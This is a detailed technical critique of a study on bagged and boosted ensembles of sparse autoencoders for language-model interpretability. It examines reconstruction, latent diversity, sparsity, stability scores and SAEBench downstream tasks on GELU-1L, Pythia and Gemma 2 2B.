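The first SAE in a boosted ensemble explains about 90% of the variance, and later SAEs explain a much smaller share of the error they receive. If each of the other seven removed an equal share, that share would be about 16% on GELU-1L, 41% on Pythia-160M and 32% on Gemma 2 2B (calculated from the first and last errors). The error one SAE leaves seems to be hard for another SAE of the same kind to express, though the seven together still remove most of the error left by the first.

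Gadgil and colleagues again found that ensembles reconstructed activations better than the expanded SAE did. They also compared all four methods by a cross-entropy score, replacing the activation inside the language model with its reconstruction and measuring how much of the model's ability to predict the next token remained. A score of 1 means that none of this ability was lost.

| Language model | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
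|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.977 | 0.978 | 0.983 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.978 | 0.978 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An SAE with eight times the latents scored almost the same as the base SAE, so size alone evidently doesn't explain the gains. The similar scores are surprising, though, and one possible reason is that the expanded SAE was poorly trained.

The scores also leave little room for improvement, because a base SAE already preserves nearly 98% of the language model's predictive ability. On Pythia-160M, squared error drops from 33.0 to 0.8, but preserved predictive ability rises by only about two percentage points.

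### Near-duplicates in the dictionary

To check whether boosting avoids repeated latents, Gadgil and colleagues counted, in the first version of their paper, the latents that had no neighbour in the dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.7:

| Language model | Single SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 16,277 of 16,384 | 53,087 of 131,072 | 130,913 of 131,072 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,805 of 16,128 | 50,390 of 129,024 | 117,018 of 129,024 |
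| Gemma 2 2B | 16,013 of 16,128 | 58,860 of 129,024 | 128,416 of 129,024 |

Other similarity thresholds gave different totals but kept boosting ahead.

This count understates the diversity of a bagged dictionary because it drops every member of a duplicated group instead of keeping one, so a direction that all eight runs learn adds nothing to the total. On GELU-1L, the count excludes 77,985 bagged latents. If they form groups of eight, with one latent from each run, they represent about 9,700 further directions, and if they form pairs, about 39,000. Assuming the groups don't overlap, the bagged dictionary would then have between 63,000 and 92,000 distinct directions, which is more than the 53,087 counted but still well short of boosting's total.

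The figures for bagging can also be read less favourably. If a latent in a bagged dictionary has no neighbour above 0.7, none of the other seven runs found it, so it is close to being an orphan. Such latents make up 41% of the dictionary on GELU-1L, 39% on Pythia-160M and 46% on Gemma 2 2B, not far from the 35% orphan share that Paulo and Belrose found with a stricter matching rule. A measure that rises with the number of orphans gives an ensemble a higher score for containing latents that a new run would probably not reproduce.

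With boosting on GELU-1L, only 159 of the 131,072 latents have a near-duplicate. The later SAEs must therefore be lowering the error by some means other than relearning earlier directions to increase coefficients that were too small, even though the sparsity penalty makes such shrinkage likely. On Pythia-160M, about 12,000 latents have a near-duplicate. TopK may be partly responsible, because it lets each SAE keep up to 128 latents active however little error is left to explain.

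However, a lack of duplicates doesn't make the new directions meaningful, because random directions would pass the same test. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.044. A similarity of 0.7 is 16 standard deviations away, so a dictionary of 131,072 random directions would almost certainly get a perfect score. SAEs often contain dead latents, which never fire. A latent that is dead from the start of training gets no signal from the reconstruction error, so it may stay near its random initial direction and still count as a distinct feature.

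Gadgil and colleagues dropped the count from the final version. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they claim better reconstruction and stability than an expanded SAE and no longer mention diversity.

### Connectivity

The measure of diversity that remains in the final version is called connectivity. It comes from Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, who studied SAEs on vision models. Take a matrix $\mathbf C$ with one row per token and one column per latent, where each entry is a coefficient. For a dictionary of $m$ latents,

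$$\text{Connectivity}=1-\frac{1}{m^2}\left\lVert\mathbf C^\top\mathbf C\right\rVert_0$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the nonzero entries. The entry of $\mathbf C^\top\mathbf C$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the sum, over all tokens, of latent $i$'s coefficient times latent $j$'s. As coefficients aren't negative, this sum is above zero if the two latents fire together on at least one token. The fraction is therefore the share of pairs that ever fire together, and connectivity is the share that never do.

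Gadgil and colleagues describe the score in the opposite way, as a measure of how many distinct pairs fire together. Fel and colleagues also write that a high score means many concepts can combine, and *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) repeats both the formula and this interpretation.

The connectivity values published in *Archetypal SAE* fit the formula rather than the description of connectivity as the share of concept pairs that fire together. Fel and colleagues used dictionaries of 2,000 concepts, with 90% of the coefficients at zero, so about 200 concepts fire on a typical token. One such token produces 200² of the 2,000² possible pairs, so under that description connectivity would be at least 0.01. The reported values for ordinary SAEs were between 0.000 and 0.003.

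On GELU-1L, the base SAE and the bagged ensemble both had a connectivity of 0.307, while the boosted ensemble had 0.945. This means that 69% of pairs in the base SAE fired together at least once in the test data, compared with only 5.5% in the boosted ensemble. The other models show the same pattern, with smaller differences:

| Language model | Base SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
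| GELU-1L | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.945 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.986 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.768 | 0.769 | 0.989 |

Boosted latents thus occur in fewer combinations. This could be good if it means that the latents are specialised, but connectivity can't distinguish a dictionary of specialised latents from one whose latents are mostly inactive. Rare firing also raises the score, and a dead latent raises it most because it never fires together with anything. For example, the boosted GELU-1L ensemble would score 0.945 if about 77% of its latents were silent on the test tokens and every pair of the others fired together at least once. This calculation illustrates the range of possibilities and is not an estimate.

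### Interpretability and narrower latents

Automated interpretability scores are more informative here, because a latent has to fire on some text before a language model can describe it. Gadgil and colleagues reported these averages, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Language model | Base SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.690 ± 0.128 | 0.738 ± 0.147 | 0.863 ± 0.005 |
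| Pythia-160M | 0.840 ± 0.003 | 0.857 ± 0.004 | 0.852 ± 0.018 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.803 ± 0.006 | 0.799 ± 0.008 | 0.814 ± 0.002 |

The bagged column is a check on noise in the scores. Bagging does not change each SAE's latents, so on average they should be exactly as interpretable as those of a base SAE. But on Pythia-160M, the bagged ensemble scored 0.017 higher, which is more than the two confidence intervals can account for. The scoring procedure must vary in some way that the intervals do not capture, perhaps in which latents are scored. Boosting's advantages of 0.012 on Pythia-160M and 0.011 on Gemma 2 2B are smaller than that, so they are best treated as ties.

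Boosting has a large measured lead only on GELU-1L, where the base SAE's score is too uncertain to tell how big the improvement is. In all three models, there is no sign that boosted latents are harder to interpret than ordinary ones. This counts in favour of boosting, since the later SAEs could easily have learned mostly noise.

In the examples that Gadgil and colleagues give, latents from early boosting rounds respond to broad patterns and those from later rounds to narrow ones. This would be expected if the first SAE captures the common patterns, which account for most of the variance, and later SAEs capture the rarer ones. The first version of the paper also suggests that later latents may be tied to edge cases in the training data, which would make them less useful for detecting general concepts.

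A shift towards narrow latents could itself raise the interpretability scores, because a latent that fires on a single word is easier to describe accurately than one that fires on a style of argument. Gerasimov and colleagues found that high scores are also possible on a language model with random weights. The scores are therefore better evidence that the boosted latents fire in regular ways than that the language model uses them.

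### How sparse is an ensemble?

The main objection to these results is that the ensembles are hardly sparse. The first version of the paper gives the share of latents active on an average token. Multiplying it by the size of the dictionary gives the approximate number of active latents (L0):

| Language model | Entries per activation | Base SAE | Boosting | Naive bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 512 | 380 | 790 | 3,000 |
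| Pythia-160M | 768 | 128 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 950 | 2,700 | 7,600 |

Except for Pythia-160M, these are calculations from rounded figures, so the value for boosting on GELU-1L could be anywhere from about 720 to 850.

An SAE is supposed to replace a long list of hard-to-read numbers with a short list of readable ones, but in all three cases the ensemble has more active latents than the activation has entries. This also makes perfect reconstruction much less impressive. If coefficients could take either sign, any 768 linearly independent directions would be enough to reconstruct every 768-entry activation exactly, whether or not the directions meant anything. SAE coefficients can't be negative, which makes exact reconstruction somewhat harder, but 1,024 active latents still leave a great deal of freedom to fit the activation.

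The number of active latents can't fully explain boosting's low error. On Pythia-160M, bagged and boosted ensembles both use 1,024 latents per token, but the boosted error is about 29 times smaller. On the other two models, boosting has a lower error than bagging despite using far fewer active latents. Choosing coefficients in sequence makes better use of a given number of latents than averaging does.

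The table also shows that the first SAE in a boosted ensemble has more active latents than the later ones. On GELU-1L, the first SAE accounts for about 380 of the 790 active latents, and the other seven average about 60 each. On Gemma 2 2B, the first has about 950, and the later ones average about 250. This drop is expected when the sparsity penalty stays fixed while the residuals shrink, and it fits the finding that later latents are narrower.

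Too many active latents can also damage the features themselves. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, although many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

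They then looked for the best L0 on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer that Gadgil and colleagues used. They looked for the L0 that minimized the average similarity between all pairs of decoder directions, because mixed latents tend to resemble one another. The minimum occurred at an L0 near 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. Detecting concepts with a few latents also worked best at roughly these values. At an L0 of 2,000, the BatchTopK latents showed clear signs of mixing.

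It is fairer to compare those numbers with the base SAE's L0 of about 950 than with the ensemble's 2,700 or 7,600, because no member of the ensemble trained at such a high L0. Even 950 is more than three times the best value that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found for JumpReLU, probably because of the 90% target for explained variance. In their experiments, however, JumpReLU tolerates a high L0 much better than BatchTopK does, and they consider too low an L0 perhaps worse than too high a one. The Gemma SAEs may well contain many good latents, but they are a questionable starting point for testing whether ensembles find better features.

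Gadgil and colleagues trained their expanded SAE to have about the same L0 as the boosted ensemble, and boosting still reconstructed activations better. This partly answers the sparsity objection, because if the advantage came only from a larger dictionary or more active latents, the expanded SAE should have had it too. The interpretability scores are another reason not to dismiss the boosted latents as meaningless.

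On two of the three models, the bagged ensemble is compared with an expanded SAE that has far fewer active latents. The ensemble has about 2.8 times as many on Gemma 2 2B and 3.8 times as many on GELU-1L (calculated from the L0 targets). Gadgil and colleagues say that they couldn't get an expanded SAE to match the ensemble's L0, even with a very small sparsity penalty, and that much of that L0 comes from redundant latents. The two have roughly equal L0 only on Pythia-160M, where bagging's cross-entropy score is just half a percentage point higher.

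Even when two SAEs have the same L0, the one with the lower reconstruction error can have the worse dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave an SAE the true features of their artificial data but allowed it an L0 of only 5, and its squared error was 4.88. An SAE trained at that L0 had an error of 2.73, though all its latents were mixtures of those features. The L0 in this experiment was below the true one, whereas the ensembles' L0 is too high.

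A more demanding test would keep the ensemble as sparse as the base SAE. On Pythia-160M, for example, eight boosted SAEs with $k=16$ would together activate at most 128 latents per token, the same limit as one base SAE with $k=128$. Gadgil and colleagues kept the base settings for every member, so their results show what boosting gains when more latents can be active, but not whether it would outperform the base SAE at the same sparsity.

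## Are the features of an ensemble more reproducible?

Gadgil and colleagues use a stability score to measure whether another team, starting from different seeds, would find the same features, which reconstruction quality doesn't show. Naive bagging scores slightly higher than a single base SAE, boosting scores about the same, and the expanded SAE scores much lower. But bagging's gain follows from how the score works, and on Pythia-160M the expanded SAE scores little higher than a set of random directions would.

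### The stability score

To compute the score, Gadgil and colleagues repeat a whole training procedure $S$ times. Run $s$ produces a dictionary of $m$ directions $\mathbf f_i^{(s)}$, each of unit length, and its stability is

$$\text{Stability}_s=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{s'\neq s,\;j}\;\big\langle \mathbf f_i^{(s)},\mathbf f_j^{(s')}\big\rangle$$

The formula averages the similarity between each latent in run $s$ and its closest match among all the latents in the other runs. A score of 1 would mean that every latent has an exact copy in at least one other run. Here $S$ is 5, and each "run" of an ensemble is a complete set of eight SAEs.

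Paulo and Belrose used the average highest similarity, which they trace to Braun and colleagues, to compare two SAEs at a time. Gadgil and colleagues instead pooled the latents of all four other runs as candidates. A latent gets full credit if at least one of the four runs contains it, so even the base SAE's score overstates how much of its dictionary a single new run would reproduce.

| Language model | Base SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting | Expanded SAE |
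|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.705 | 0.745 | 0.707 | 0.372 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.677 | 0.731 | 0.680 | 0.204 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.581 | 0.633 | 0.583 | 0.268 |

Bagging's gains of 0.04 to 0.05 are too large to be noise, since the 95% confidence intervals for the base SAE and the two ensembles are no wider than ±0.003.

### Bagging gives each latent more candidates

Averaging the outputs of a bagged ensemble changes none of its members' decoder directions, so it can't make any latent easier to find again.

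Bagging does increase the number of candidates for each latent's match. With five runs of the base SAE, a latent can find its match in four other SAEs. Five bagged runs contain 40 SAEs, so a latent can find its match in any of the 32 that belong to the other four ensembles. On GELU-1L, that raises the number of candidates from 65,536 to 524,288. Extra candidates can improve a latent's best match but can't make it worse. Training 33 base SAEs and comparing one with the other 32 should give the same score as bagging, without averaging anything.

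Suppose that each new SAE contains a given latent with probability $p$, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of $n$ SAEs contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each new SAE has a 10% chance ($p$) of containing a match for the latent, the chance that at least one does is 34% among four SAEs and 97% among 32. The latent is no more reproducible with 32 SAEs than with one, because $p$ is the same.

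Chance resemblance among the extra candidates would explain only a small part of the gain. For random directions, going from four SAEs to 32 would raise the score by about 0.02 on GELU-1L and Pythia-160M and 0.01 on Gemma 2 2B (calculated from the dictionary sizes). The additional SAEs must therefore contain genuine counterparts that the first four lacked. This better coverage is useful to someone who wants a catalogue of the latents that training can find. It doesn't show that two teams would end up with the same catalogue, because the match for a latent from one ensemble can come from any of four others.

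Gerasimov and colleagues avoid the problem by checking each run separately and reporting the share of runs in which a latent reappears. More runs make that share more precise without increasing it.

### The expanded SAE and the random baseline

The expanded SAE scores much lower than the ensembles, and the number of candidates can't explain the gap because the expanded SAE has as many latents as an ensemble. For bagging, though, the gap is more informative about the expanded SAE than about ensembles. A bagged ensemble contains the base latents plus extra candidates, so it should always score at least as high as the base SAE. It will then beat any expanded SAE that is less stable than the base SAE, whatever the reason for the instability.

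Some loss is expected, since larger dictionaries overlap less between seeds. Knowing what an untrained dictionary would score would help in judging whether the loss here is suspiciously large. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) uses random unit vectors as this baseline when comparing SAEs of different sizes.

In $d$ dimensions, the largest of $n$ cosine similarities between a fixed direction and random ones is roughly

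$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

On Pythia-160M, $d$ is 768 and the other four expanded SAEs supply 516,096 candidates, so the formula gives about 0.18. This is slightly too high for dictionaries of this size, and a more exact calculation gives 0.17. The expanded SAE scored 0.204.

At most about 6% of that dictionary's 129,024 latents, or about 8,300, could meet the usual standard for a match, a similarity of 0.7, in even one of four other runs. The share would be that high only if every good match barely reached 0.7. This limit assumes that the remaining latents match at least as well as random ones.

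The other two expanded SAEs look healthier. For a rough comparison, suppose that every latent either has a perfect match or does no better than a random direction. Each score then translates into a number of reproducible latents. The first column and the last two are calculations:

| Language model | Score of random directions | Score of expanded SAE | Reproducible latents in base SAE | Reproducible latents in expanded SAE |
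|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.21 | 0.372 | 10,000 | 27,000 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.17 | 0.204 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.10 | 0.268 | 9,000 | 24,000 |

These counts are only a rough guide, because real similarities are not all-or-nothing and some of these latents could be near-duplicates that share a match. Still, they suggest that on GELU-1L and Gemma 2 2B the expanded SAE may contain more reproducible latents than the base SAE, along with many less reproducible ones that lower the average. On Pythia-160M it seems to contain fewer, even though it is eight times as large, which looks like a failure of training rather than an ordinary effect of size.

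### Dead latents or too many active ones?

Dead latents would produce a score like this, because their near-random directions differ from run to run and should match no better than chance. Gadgil and colleagues don't report how many latents were dead in any of their SAEs. Their code is in the paper's supplementary material but apparently not in a public repository. No reviewer seems to have raised the question publicly.

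The closest evidence comes from the TopK SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained on Pythia-70m, whose activations have 512 entries. They called a latent live if it fired at least 100 times on 1.31 million test tokens. With $k=64$ latents active per token, 97% of the latents were live. The share fell to 89% at $k=128$ and to 21% at $k=256$, which is half the number of entries in an activation.

This happened even though Lim and colleagues took two standard precautions, starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a loss term to revive latents that had stopped firing. The loss Gadgil and colleagues give for their own SAEs has no such term. Their expanded Pythia SAE was also further into the range where trouble would be expected, because it needed about 1,024 active latents to match the boosted ensemble on activations with 768 entries.

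Too little training in total is a less convincing explanation for Pythia. If the expanded SAE trained on the same 800 million tokens as the base SAE, the average number of times that a latent fired during training would be

$$\frac{\text{tokens}\times L_0}{m}$$

The average latent fired about 6.3 million times during training in both SAEs, because the expanded one has eight times as many latents and activates eight times as many on each token. If many latents were still undertrained, the firing must have been concentrated in a minority of them, as it was in the SAEs of Lim and colleagues at $k=256$.

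Undertraining is more plausible on the other two models. The same calculation gives about 5 million firings per latent for the expanded SAE on GELU-1L, compared with 19 million for the base SAE. On Gemma 2 2B, the figures are 17 million and 47 million. The expanded SAE's settings were meant to match the boosted ensemble's L0, which on these models is well below eight times the base SAE's.

A high $k$ can also make live latents less reproducible, because many sets of directions can then reconstruct the activation about equally well. In Lim and colleagues' runs at $k=256$, even live latents seldom recurred. The expanded Pythia SAE could therefore have scored badly even with few dead latents, but its score is so close to random that a large share of dead latents is the more likely explanation. Its results on downstream tasks are mostly close to the base SAE's, so part of the dictionary did learn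 useful directions.

One quick check would be to look for the base SAE's latents in the expanded SAE. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* reports that, in early layers, more than 80% of a smaller dictionary's features had a match above 0.9 in a larger one. A much lower figure on Pythia-160M would suggest that the expanded SAE had failed to learn even the directions that a small SAE learns easily.

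### Why boosting scores the same as the base SAE

Boosting scores lower than bagging, which Gadgil and colleagues explain as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. Because boosting aims to reduce bias, it may learn more specific features, which may vary more between runs.

The scores show little sign of such a trade-off. Boosting removed at least 70% of the base SAE's reconstruction error without losing stability. The expanded SAE was much less stable than the base SAE, but preserved the language model's predictions no better or only slightly better. Single SAEs provide some support for a trade-off, since a higher $k$ improves reconstruction but makes more latents unstable. However, Gerasimov and colleagues also built dictionaries from recurring latents with almost no loss of explained variance.

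Boosting's scores are harder to interpret than bagging's because it isn't clear how many of the candidates are relevant. A boosted run also has eight times as many latents as a base run. But the fifth SAE in a boosted ensemble trains on what the first four leave unexplained, so the best matches for its latents are probably in the fifth SAEs of the other runs. If so, each latent has only about four relevant SAEs, as in the base comparison, and equal scores would mean that boosted latents are about as reproducible as base ones. If latents from every stage can match one another, boosting had the same advantage as bagging but scored barely higher than the base SAE, which would make its latents less reproducible than the base SAE's.

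There is reason to expect later stages to be less reproducible, because the first SAEs of two boosted runs make different errors and the second SAEs train on those errors. This matters most on Gemma 2 2B, where the errors of independent runs agree least, so the two second SAEs train on data with little in common.

A finding by Lim and colleagues suggests the same thing. They measured how crowded each latent's surroundings are, using its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Crowded latents recurred more often across runs than isolated ones, although they had expected the opposite because they thought every run would be forced to find the isolated ones. When one latent recurred in both other runs and another recurred in neither, the recurring latent was the more crowded one about 82% of the time, but the one that fired more often only 61% of the time. Boosting tends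 to add directions unlike the existing ones, and these may be the isolated kind that recurs less often. This inference is loose because Lim and colleagues measured crowding within single TopK SAEs, not across the stages of an ensemble.

Given all this, it is odd that boosting's stability is within 0.003 of the base SAE's on all three models. The later SAEs supply seven eighths of the latents, so their average stability would have to be almost exactly that of the first. That could be a coincidence. Or the calculation may have covered only the first SAE's latents but looked for their matches in whole ensembles, which would put the score just above the base SAE's, as it is on all three models. This is speculation, and the published formula averages over every latent.

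It is also unclear what differed between the five boosting runs. In the caption to their Gemma results, Gadgil and colleagues say that the naive bagging runs used different initial weights, but they don't mention boosting. Their boosting algorithm draws random weights at every stage, so all eight SAEs probably differed from run to run. If the runs had instead shared their first SAE, an eighth of the latents would have had perfect matches, and the others would have averaged about 0.67, 0.63 and 0.52 on the three models (calculated from the scores). The runs can't have been identical throughout, because the final error on Pythia-160M varied widely (mean 0.85, confidence interval ±0.55).

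Scoring each stage separately would settle much of this, and it requires only the decoder directions of the five boosted ensembles, with no further training.

### A fairer test

A fairer comparison would first remove dead latents and report how many there were. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses a simple filter that keeps a latent only if the cosine similarity between its encoder and decoder vectors is above 0.1. In the SAEs studied there, nearly all latents were well above or well below this threshold, so its exact value hardly mattered.

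Every method should then have the same number of candidates and be compared with one new run at a time, since that is what a second team would have. The comparison should also match latents one to one. This makes little difference for single SAEs, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but it could matter more in a bagged ensemble, where up to eight copies of a latent can all match the same partner.

One-to-one matching removes only part of an ensemble's advantage. Suppose again that each SAE contains a given latent with probability 10%, and compare two bagged ensembles of eight SAEs. If copies may share a partner, a copy in the first ensemble has a 57% chance of having a match in the second. One-to-one matching lowers this to about 45%, still far above the 10% for two single SAEs. The rest of the advantage disappears only when ensembles and single SAEs are compared with the same number of candidates.

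The expanded SAE also has to be trained well enough for the comparison to be fair. For its latents to fire as many times on average as the base SAE's, it would need about four times as many training tokens on GELU-1L and three times as many on Gemma 2 2B. On Pythia-160M, more tokens might not help unless the training also kept latents alive. A version with a lower $k$ there would show how much of the instability came from activating too many latents.

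Random directions give a reasonable first estimate of the floor, but trained dictionaries have dense and sparse regions that can affect chance matches. Lim and colleagues controlled for this by randomly rotating the whole partner dictionary, which keeps the angles between its latents but destroys any correspondence with the other run. No latent had a match above 0.7 in a rotated dictionary, so matches at the usual threshold are very unlikely to arise by chance from crowding.

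Naive bagging and the base SAE would tie in a test with equal numbers of candidates, because averaging the outputs of eight base SAEs doesn't change their latents. Making a dictionary more reproducible than the SAEs it came from requires selecting among their latents, for example by keeping only those that recur.

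## Performance on downstream tasks

Gadgil and colleagues also tested ensembles on practical tasks, such as detecting a concept in text or removing a gender cue from a classifier. Naive bagging is usually best at detecting a concept with a single latent, while boosting is usually best at removing the cue. Bagging does badly on most tests that need several different latents, because many of its latents are copies of one another.

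The tests come from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a public evaluation suite. For Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, Gadgil and colleagues reused the SAEs from their reconstruction experiments. They also trained ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents on layer 4 of Pythia-70M, using 100 million tokens and settings from earlier work. Scores are means over five runs with 95% confidence intervals.

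### Detecting a concept with one latent

The simplest test measures how well one latent separates texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. The SAE encodes every token, and the test averages each latent's coefficients over the text. It then picks the latent whose average differs most between training texts with and without the concept. A logistic regression learns to classify texts from that latent's average alone, and the score is its accuracy on new texts.

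Gadgil and colleagues used four tasks: the sentiment of Amazon reviews, the programming language of GitHub code, the topic of news articles, and the language of European Parliament documents.

| Model and task | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| Sentiment | 0.663 ± 0.009 | 0.636 ± 0.007 | 0.702 ± 0.027 | 0.663 ± 0.013 |
| Code | 0.777 ± 0.032 | 0.740 ± 0.059 | 0.813 ± 0.002 | 0.762 ± 0.029 |
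| News | 0.810 ± 0.009 | 0.826 ± 0.003 | 0.819 ± 0.012 | 0.798 ± 0.032 |
| Parliament | 0.938 ± 0.012 | 0.942 ± 0.005 | 0.945 ± 0.002 | 0.939 ± 0.008 |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | | |
| Sentiment | 0.797 ± 0.058 | 0.786 ± 0.091 | 0.883 ± 0.029 | 0.816 ± 0.053 |
| Code | 0.666 ± 0.023 | 0.676 ± 0.011 | 0.691 ± 0.005 | 0.692 ± 0.004 |
| News | 0.828 ± 0.027 | 0.811 ± 0.026 | 0.863 ± 0.009 | 0.828 ± 0.039 |
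| Parliament | 0.835 ± 0.047 | 0.738 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.008 | 0.867 ± 0.003 |

Bagging has a higher mean than the base SAE on all eight tasks in the table and on all four with Pythia-70M, where it leads by at most 0.013. The confidence intervals don't overlap on only two of the twelve, sentiment and code on Pythia-160M. On Gemma, the intervals for sentiment and news overlap by just 0.001, so those gains are probably real too. Bagging also beats the expanded SAE on seven of the eight tasks in the table. Chance is unlikely to explain such consistent results, although tasks on the same model aren't independent tests because they use the same SAEs.

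This advantage comes from having more latents to choose from, not from averaging. Bagging divides every coefficient by eight, which doesn't change the ranking of the latents, so the test selects the highest-ranked latent from all eight base SAEs. Extra candidates also raised bagging's stability score, but here they are useful because someone who needs a detector only has to find one good latent.

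Boosting scores higher than the base SAE on six of the twelve tasks, lower on four and the same on two. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that boosting's latents may be too specific to match general concepts. The selection rule may also contribute to these mixed results. It favours latents with large coefficients, and the residuals shrink from stage to stage, so it may mostly choose latents from the first SAE, which is trained exactly like a base SAE.

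### Detecting a concept with five latents

With five latents instead of one, bagging goes from first place to last. These are the results for Pythia-70M:

| Task | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.702 ± 0.015 | 0.703 ± 0.005 | 0.689 ± 0.015 | 0.708 ± 0.016 |
| Code | 0.805 ± 0.004 | 0.786 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.005 | 0.795 ± 0.016 |
| News | 0.851 ± 0.005 | 0.862 ± 0.011 | 0.783 ± 0.023 | 0.863 ± 0.008 |
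| Parliament | 0.981 ± 0.003 | 0.986 ± 0.001 | 0.952 ± 0.004 | 0.988 ± 0.000 |

Bagging is clearly worse than the base SAE on every task except sentiment, where the intervals overlap. Bagging probably does worse because its five top-ranked latents are often copies of one latent from different runs, so the other four add little information for the classifier. On code, using five latents instead of one raised the base SAE's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points, from 0.711 to 0.805, but raised bagging's by only 1.3 points.

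Boosting has the highest mean on three of the four tasks, but it beats the expanded SAE by at most 0.005 on each of those three. The two are practically tied.

These detection scores are fairly trustworthy compared with other SAE benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) evaluated one fixed Gemma SAE five times with different seeds and found that the scores had a standard deviation of 0.009 with one latent and 0.003 with five. On artificial data with known features, SAEs with better dictionaries also tended to score higher.

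But detection depends only on when a latent fires. When Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder directions among its latents, accuracy with five latents went from 0.858 to 0.857. Bagging's success with one latent is therefore evidence about the encoders, but little evidence about whether the dictionary's directions are right.

### Removing a spurious cue

Spurious correlation removal does use the decoder directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned an earlier procedure that needed human judgement into an automatic test. For the professor and nurse pair, it works like this:

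1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The classifier learns to rely partly on gender.
2. Train a second classifier, or probe, to detect gender.
3. Score each latent by its contribution to the gender probe. The score is $(\mathbf f\cdot\mathbf p)(\bar c_{+}-\bar c_{-})$, where $\mathbf f$ is the latent's decoder direction, $\mathbf p$ holds the probe's weights, and $\bar c_{+}$ and $\bar c_{-}$ are the latent's mean coefficients for the two genders.
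4. Set the 20 latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, to zero. Add back whatever part of the activation the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latents change.
5. Test the profession classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession.

The final score is

$$S_{SHIFT}=\frac{A_{abl}-A_{biased}}{A_{oracle}-A_{biased}}$$

where $A_{biased}$ is the classifier's accuracy before the latents are removed, $A_{abl}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{oracle}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 70% and the oracle reaches 90%, the score is one third. A negative score means that the removal made the classifier worse.

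| Model and profession pair | Base SAE | Expanded SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pythia-160M** | | | | |
| Professor / nurse | 0.626 ± 0.134 | 0.559 ± 0.102 | 0.700 ± 0.006 | 0.778 ± 0.038 |
| Architect / journalist | 0.485 ± 0.125 | 0.703 ± 0.085 | 0.770 ± 0.002 | 0.802 ± 0.053 |
| Surgeon / psychologist | 0.543 ± 0.262 | 0.729 ± 0.080 | 0.709 ± 0.006 | 0.746 ± 0.108 |
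| Attorney / teacher | 0.318 ± 0.105 | 0.358 ± 0.046 | 0.414 ± 0.002 | 0.341 ± 0.029 |
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | | |
| Professor / nurse | 0.406 ± 0.007 | 0.154 ± 0.127 | 0.415 ± 0.137 | 0.594 ± 0.037 |
| Architect / journalist | −0.391 ± 0.122 | −0.339 ± 0.177 | −0.259 ± 0.029 | −0.528 ± 0.160 |
| Surgeon / psychologist | 0.206 ± 0.122 | 0.291 ± 0.106 | 0.121 ± 0.064 | 0.415 ± 0.177 |
| Attorney / teacher | −0.126 ± 0.141 | −0.252 ± 0.269 | −0.099 ± 0.061 | 0.237 ± 0.076 |

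Boosting has the highest mean on at least three of the four pairs for each model, and on all four for Pythia-70M. Its best score on Pythia-70M is 0.066 ± 0.016, compared with 0.039 ± 0.008 for the base SAE. If the gap between the biased classifier and the oracle were 30 percentage points, a score of 0.066 would be an improvement of about two points. The model's small size may not fully explain these low scores, because Karvonen et al. (2024) reported that SAEs on Pythia-70M could remove a spurious signal effectively.

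Across the three models, boosting has a higher mean than the base SAE on 11 of 12 pairs, and the intervals don't overlap on five of those. The exception is architects and journalists on Gemma, where all four methods made the classifier worse and boosting worsened it the most.

The intervals for bagging on Pythia-160M are surprisingly narrow, between 20 and 60 times narrower than the base SAE's. One might expect averaging over eight independent SAEs to make them only about three times narrower. This may be because the five runs were not fully independent ensembles. If so, the intervals understate how much a newly trained ensemble would differ.

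Boosting's results on Gemma also look less impressive next to those of a publicly available SAE. Boosting averages 0.18 over the four pairs, compared with 0.02 for the base SAE (calculated from the table). Chanin tested a Gemma Scope SAE of about the same size as the base SAE, on the same layer and four pairs, and got 0.21 after removing only ten latents. That SAE had an L0 of about 125, whereas the base SAE's is about 950. The evaluations may differ in their details, but boosting eight SAEs seems to have done no better than using one SAE with a more typical L0.

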